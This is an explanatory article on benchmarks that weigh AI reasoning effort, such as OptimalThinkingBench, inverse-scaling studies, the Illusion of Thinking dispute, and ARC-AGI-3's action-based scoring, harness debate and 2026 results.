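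### Penalizing too little thought as well as too much

A test that only penalizes token use can't detect when a model stops thinking too early. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,460 easy questions with 610 hard ones. An easy question might ask for the length in centimeters of a one-meter steel rod. A correct answer earns 1 − k/1,000 of a mark, where k is the number of thinking tokens, and nothing if k exceeds 1,000. On the hard questions, which include mazes, logic puzzles and competition mathematics, only accuracy counts. The final score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two sets, so a low score on either pulls it down sharply.

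| Model | Easy, accuracy | Easy, after token charge | Hard, accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3% | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 97.4% | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 96.9% | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98.3% | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |

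OpenAI's o3 had the highest final score of the 33 models. With thinking on, Qwen3 solved almost three times as many hard problems and slightly more easy ones, but its final score fell because it used an average of 1,632 tokens on the easy questions. A user with mostly hard questions would still choose thinking mode, despite its lower score.

Part of the contrast comes from how Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions. They included a general easy question only if a model without a thinking mode answered it correctly eight times out of eight. They included a type of hard problem only if a small thinking model beat a large non-thinking one on it by more than 10 points. The charge also applies only to text that the model marks as thinking, so a model that reasons at length in its visible reply is not charged for it.

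### When longer thinking lowered accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer thinking would make models less accurate. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and must give the number of fruits you have, which is always two.

The experiments varied the length of thinking in two ways. In the controlled tests, the model was asked to think more or less. In the natural tests, it chose how long to think, and the shortest and longest of its five replies to each question were compared. Claude Opus 4 counted almost perfectly with little or no thinking, but with long traces its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% in the controlled test with code. In the natural test with five mathematical distractions,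 DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% on its shortest replies to 30% on its longest. The traces show models trying to use every detail in the prompt, sometimes considering the simple answer and then returning to the distractions.

The controlled tests are better evidence that length itself does harm, because in the natural tests the mistake could have caused the length. The two methods sometimes give different results. DeepSeek-R1's steep fall on the counting task didn't appear in the controlled test. On logic-grid puzzles, most models did worse in their longer natural replies, but Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did better when asked to think more.

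The effect also depends on the task. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on four standard arithmetic problem sets. On a grade-prediction task, long thinking led some models toward misleading clues, but including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted the correct solution to a competition problem into a model's trace, as if the model had written it, to test whether the model would recognize it as correct. Small and mid-sized open-weight models often kept thinking for thousands of tokens and sometimes rejected the solution. Further checking is reasonable, since the model has no guarantee that the inserted text is correct, but rejecting the solution is a clearer failure. The experiment covers only the 2024 AIME and models that are now old.

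Newer models still gain from thinking on ordinary benchmarks, but the last increase in effort often adds little. Wani and colleagues compared effort settings within three model families. The last two columns show the Token Economy Score against the version without thinking:

| Model and benchmark | Change in effort | Change in accuracy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | High to extra high | +0.3 points | 1.15 | 0.68 |
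| GPT-5.5, HLE | High to extra high | +1.3 points | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 points | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 points | 8.05 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 points | 3.27 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 points | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, HLE | High to maximum | +2.4 points | 1.24 | 0.87 |

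Wani and colleagues read the two declines as signs of overthinking, but both are small. The 1.7-point decline on GPQA Diamond amounts to three or four of its 198 questions, so chance could explain it. Neither decline is nearly as large as DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30%, but these benchmarks weren't designed to distract a model.

### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that thinking models have a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

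- **Tower of Hanoi.** The model moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a line must swap places. With n of each color this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
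- **Blocks World.** The model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-thinking counterpart, V3. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well or better with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the thinking models were more accurate. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero.

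Near that point, the thinking models also began to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities and faced a limit on how far their reasoning could scale.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's strongest point is that the larger versions of River Crossing used a boat that held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. The grader gave every model zero on these cases and would have failed even the correct answer, that the task is impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of two of the puzzles, also treats the unsolvable cases as a serious flaw. Lawsen also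 writes that models lost marks for recognizing the impossibility, but doesn't count how often this happened.

The argument about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens and the one for 13 takes 81,910, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out puzzles with 13 or more disks. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, where the full list of moves needs only about 5,000 tokens. In the first version, Lawsen placed the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that the model wrote out the whole list at every step of its reasoning. In the revised version, Lawsen drops that assumption and concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

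Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the reply short. Stopping early could explain both the failures and the falling token counts. It is unclear how often this happened in the original experiment, because Shojaee and colleagues screened out replies that didn't follow the requested format, which included the list of moves.

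Rare mistakes could also make a model's accuracy on whole puzzles collapse as the puzzles get longer, even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. Lawsen points out that the chance of a flawless list of moves is the accuracy on each move raised to the power of the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

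Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, to separate knowing the method from writing out the moves. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though the trials were too few for firm conclusions. The puzzle is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have remembered the program. The test shows that the models could state a correct method, but not that they could follow it for 32,767 moves.

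The River Crossing results for six or more pairs should therefore not count. However, the unsolvable cases affect only one of the four puzzles, and the output limit explains only the failures on the largest versions of the Tower of Hanoi. The remaining results suggest that thinking models of early 2025 didn't reliably produce hundreds of correct moves in a row. That matters to anyone who needs the complete list of moves, but it doesn't establish that the models failed to understand the puzzle.

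### Accuracy as a curve

Any single score for accuracy and effort contains a decision about how much a correct answer is worth. Evaluators can leave that decision to the reader by publishing accuracy at several levels of effort. The OckBench results for GPT-5.5 show what this looks like:

| Effort | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Output cost of the test | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 26.0% | $1.60 | 25.7 |
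| Low | 1,603 | 75.0% | $9.60 | 73.5 |
| Medium | 4,692 | 86.0% | $28.20 | 82.2 |
| High | 10,018 | 88.5% | $60.10 | 81.6 |
| Extra high | 13,271 | 90.0% | $79.60 | 81.6 |

Medium effort has the highest OckScore, by 0.6 points. In the other columns, going from no effort to low effort gains 49 points for $8, while going from medium to extra high gains 4 points, or eight problems, for about $51. A student checking homework and a company looking for a costly software fault could reasonably choose different effort levels.

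A curve would also show what model A in the example would score with 4,000 tokens and what model B would score with 20,000. B could also use A's budget to make five attempts. If its mistakes were independent, at least one attempt would be right 99.97% of the time, but if it always failed on the same questions, the figure would stay at 80%. Shojaee and colleagues compared models this way on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that models without thinking roughly matched those with it. But counting a problem as solved when any attempt is right assumes that someone can pick out the right one.

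Aggarwal and colleagues plot accuracy against a token limit by taking finished replies and giving no credit to those over the limit. This method needs only one run to produce the whole curve, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had been told the limit. Effort settings do show the model adapting, although the developer decides what "high" means, and one company's setting may not match another's. A curve over tokens also leaves out other kinds of effort, such as the actions that ARC-AGI-3 counts in its scoring.

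The main drawback of separate runs is their cost. Output for the five GPT-5.5 runs cost about $179, compared with $80 for the extra-high effort run alone. Wani and colleagues cite a report that testing one thinking model on a standard set of benchmarks could cost more than $2,700 in 2025.

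## ARC-AGI-3, a test that marks down extra actions

ARC-AGI-3 includes effort in its score, measured in actions instead of tokens. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, the rules and how to win.

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and chooses an action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line. The player completes a level by covering every yellow target, and the third level adds a mirror line that the player can move. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private and harder, and the official leaderboard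 uses 55 of them.

### From actions to a score

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the benchmark's technical report, gives this rule for each solved level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The number of human actions is a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A level can earn at most 115%, and an unsolved level earns zero. The printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 2 a weight of 2. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels solved. The final score is the average across games.

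Suppose a game has four levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. Agent A solves every level in 20 actions. Agent B solves the first three levels in 10 actions each and fails the last.

| Level | Share of the game's score | A's actions | A's level score | B's actions | B's level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 25% | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 25% | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 20 | 25% | 10 | 100% |
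| 4 | 40% | 20 | 25% | Not solved | 0% |
| Game | | | **25%** | | **60%** |

Agent A finished the game, but agent B scores more than twice as much.

ARC Prize counts only moves in the game as actions, not tool calls, reasoning steps or anything else that leaves the game unchanged. A model can therefore think for an hour before each move, or write a program that simulates the game and use it to search for a plan, without lowering its score. Such thinking raises the model's ARC-AGI-3 score if it saves moves, though it would count against the model under a score that penalizes token use.

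### Whether 60% should beat 25%

B would still lead without the squaring, because A's plain ratio would give it 50%, less than B's 60%. Under the actual rule, A would have to solve every level in 12 actions or fewer to overtake B, since it would score 69% with 12 actions per level but only 59% with 13.

The designers want to measure how efficiently a player learns something new, as well as whether it eventually succeeds. An agent can finish a level without understanding it by trying every option, but the extra moves reveal this. The designers also argue that actions outside a game carry risks and use energy. Actions are also a practical measure because evaluators can count them for both people and machines. The score squares the ratio of human moves to the agent's moves because the plain ratio would give half marks for taking twice as many moves as a person, which the designers consider too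 generous.

The weights make later levels count for more because those levels require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. In the game ls20, random play beats it once in 355 attempts.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defended the formula in an online discussion as fairly standard and modeled on a measure from robot navigation. That measure, Success weighted by Path Length, also multiplies success by efficiency, but it doesn't square the ratio.

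momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the formula punishes anything below human performance so heavily that it is almost a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. This is an exaggeration, because scores of 25% for 20 actions and 69% for 12 are far from all or nothing. The more serious problem is that one number combines two results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* lists completion and efficiency as separate criteria, but a reader who sees only "25%" can't tell a slow agent that finished every level from a quick one that solved a few.

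The ranking of A and B is also debatable as a measure of learning. A learned the whole game slowly, while B learned most of it quickly but never completed the level that combines everything. Someone who needed the job finished would choose A. B would be better only where moves must be kept to a minimum and an unfinished job still has value.

Nobody tells the models that extra moves lower their scores. Their prompt gives winning as the goal, so an agent that makes a few more moves to test a theory is following its instructions. ARC Prize gave human players the same prompt and paid them $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session. The payment gave them a reason to play fast, but not necessarily to use fewer moves.

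A cut-off can affect scores more than the formula does. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level solved that slowly would score at most 4%. But players must solve the levels in order, so an agent stopped on one level can't play the later ones. Suppose an agent in the four-level game needs 60 actions for level 2 and would match the baseline on the other levels. It would score 81% without the cut-off but only 10% with it. When Han and colleagues raised the limits on both actions and time for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 47.3% to 51.7%.

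### The human baseline and the April changes

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans because it kept only games that at least two people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

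At launch, ARC Prize contrasted this 100% with scores below 1% for AI. momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get a striking result. The figures do measure different things, since the 100% is the share of games that somebody solved and the AI figure is an efficiency score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A fair comparison would therefore have roughly halved the human figure but left a very wide gap.

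ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the baseline for each level. In April 2026, it switched to the median among the players who completed the level, partly because of what it calls the "luck factor". In at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution.

For example, suppose a level has two identical doors, and finishing it takes 10 actions for players who pick the right door and 18 for those who pick the wrong one. If five of ten players guess right, the second-best player takes 10 actions. Measured against that player, an agent that guesses wrong but otherwise plays perfectly would score 31%. ARC Prize takes the upper of the two middle players as the median. Here that is the sixth-best player, who takes 18 actions, so the agent now scores 100%.

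The change makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed, such as the last level of bp35, because the median player by this definition is still the second-best. The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck, so on hard levels it describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, one weak level pulled a game's score below 100% even if the player had beaten the baseline on all the others. In the four-level game, an agent that took 12 actions on level 3 and 9 on each of the others would have scored 91%. It now scores 100%, because the extra credit from the other levels makes up for level 3. A player can therefore get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as requiring this.

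Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a point for both people and AI, so they explain very little of what happened later in the year.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. That low score comes mostly from unsolved levels, not slow solutions. With the cut-off at five times the baseline, every solved level earns at least 4% even after the squared penalty, so GPT-5.5 can have solved at most about 11% of the levels by weight.

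By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI investigated why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 grids at most.

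OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarized old history instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting alone, so the separate effect of keeping the reasoning is unknown.

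The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with an official score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But the official leaderboard uses the harder private games. On the public games, Han and colleagues calculate 40.7% for Opus 5 in the official harness, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored with OpenAI's settings.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses on the private games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to keep the reasoning and summarize long histories. The dollar amounts are the total cost of each run:

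| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More thinking often made the whole run cheaper. With the adapter, cost fell with every increase in effort. In the standard harness, maximum effort cost about half as much as no thinking and scored 27.5 points higher. A likely reason for the savings is that the model reprocesses the game's history before each move, so a plan with fewer moves costs less. Low effort in the standard harness was the exception, costing less than medium or high. It also had the lowest score, so it may have cost less because runs that failed early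 ended sooner.

Scores didn't always rise with effort either. In the standard harness, the score with no thinking was twice the score at low effort. With the adapter, the score was 1.3 points higher at high effort than at maximum effort, but a single game out of 55 is worth more than that, so the difference could be chance.

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because a game's score is capped at 100%, the benchmark can't measure how far a model is ahead of people. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve. If the finding is right, the penalty for extra actions now does little to distinguish the leading models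 from one another.

Human players are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Which harness is the fair one

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should cope with it. In a response to OpenAI's results, which The Decoder reported, Chollet wrote that general-purpose settings available to every customer are also fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if evaluators report the settings and costs.

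The adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline, since the players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. Using the same interface for every model also disadvantages some more than others. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it tests them in an unfamiliar situation.

Software built for the benchmark is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues added features to a harness one at a time and tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

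| Change, added to those above | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with grids as text | 13.33% |
| Grids as images | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two note files and advice on modeling the game | 70.05% |
| A store of all past images that the model can inspect | 94.10% |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00% |

The continuous conversation added 14 points, images added 34, and the store of past images added another 24. These gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the features. When they put text grids back into the finished harness, the score hardly changed. A text grid takes about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, so images may have helped at first by leaving room for more history.

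High scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability, because developers can study those games in advance. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran each game that scored below 80, using another model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result, which also raises the total. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence because it comes from private games and general-purpose settings.

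### Results since September

Four newer models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have confirmed that leading models are at or near the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness scores for three of them:

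| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Which model ranks first depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about 2 points in the listed scores but trails it by 11 in the standard harness.

Smaller models remain far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the foundation's open competition, where entrants had to publish their solutions and run them offline, scored 72.56%. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.
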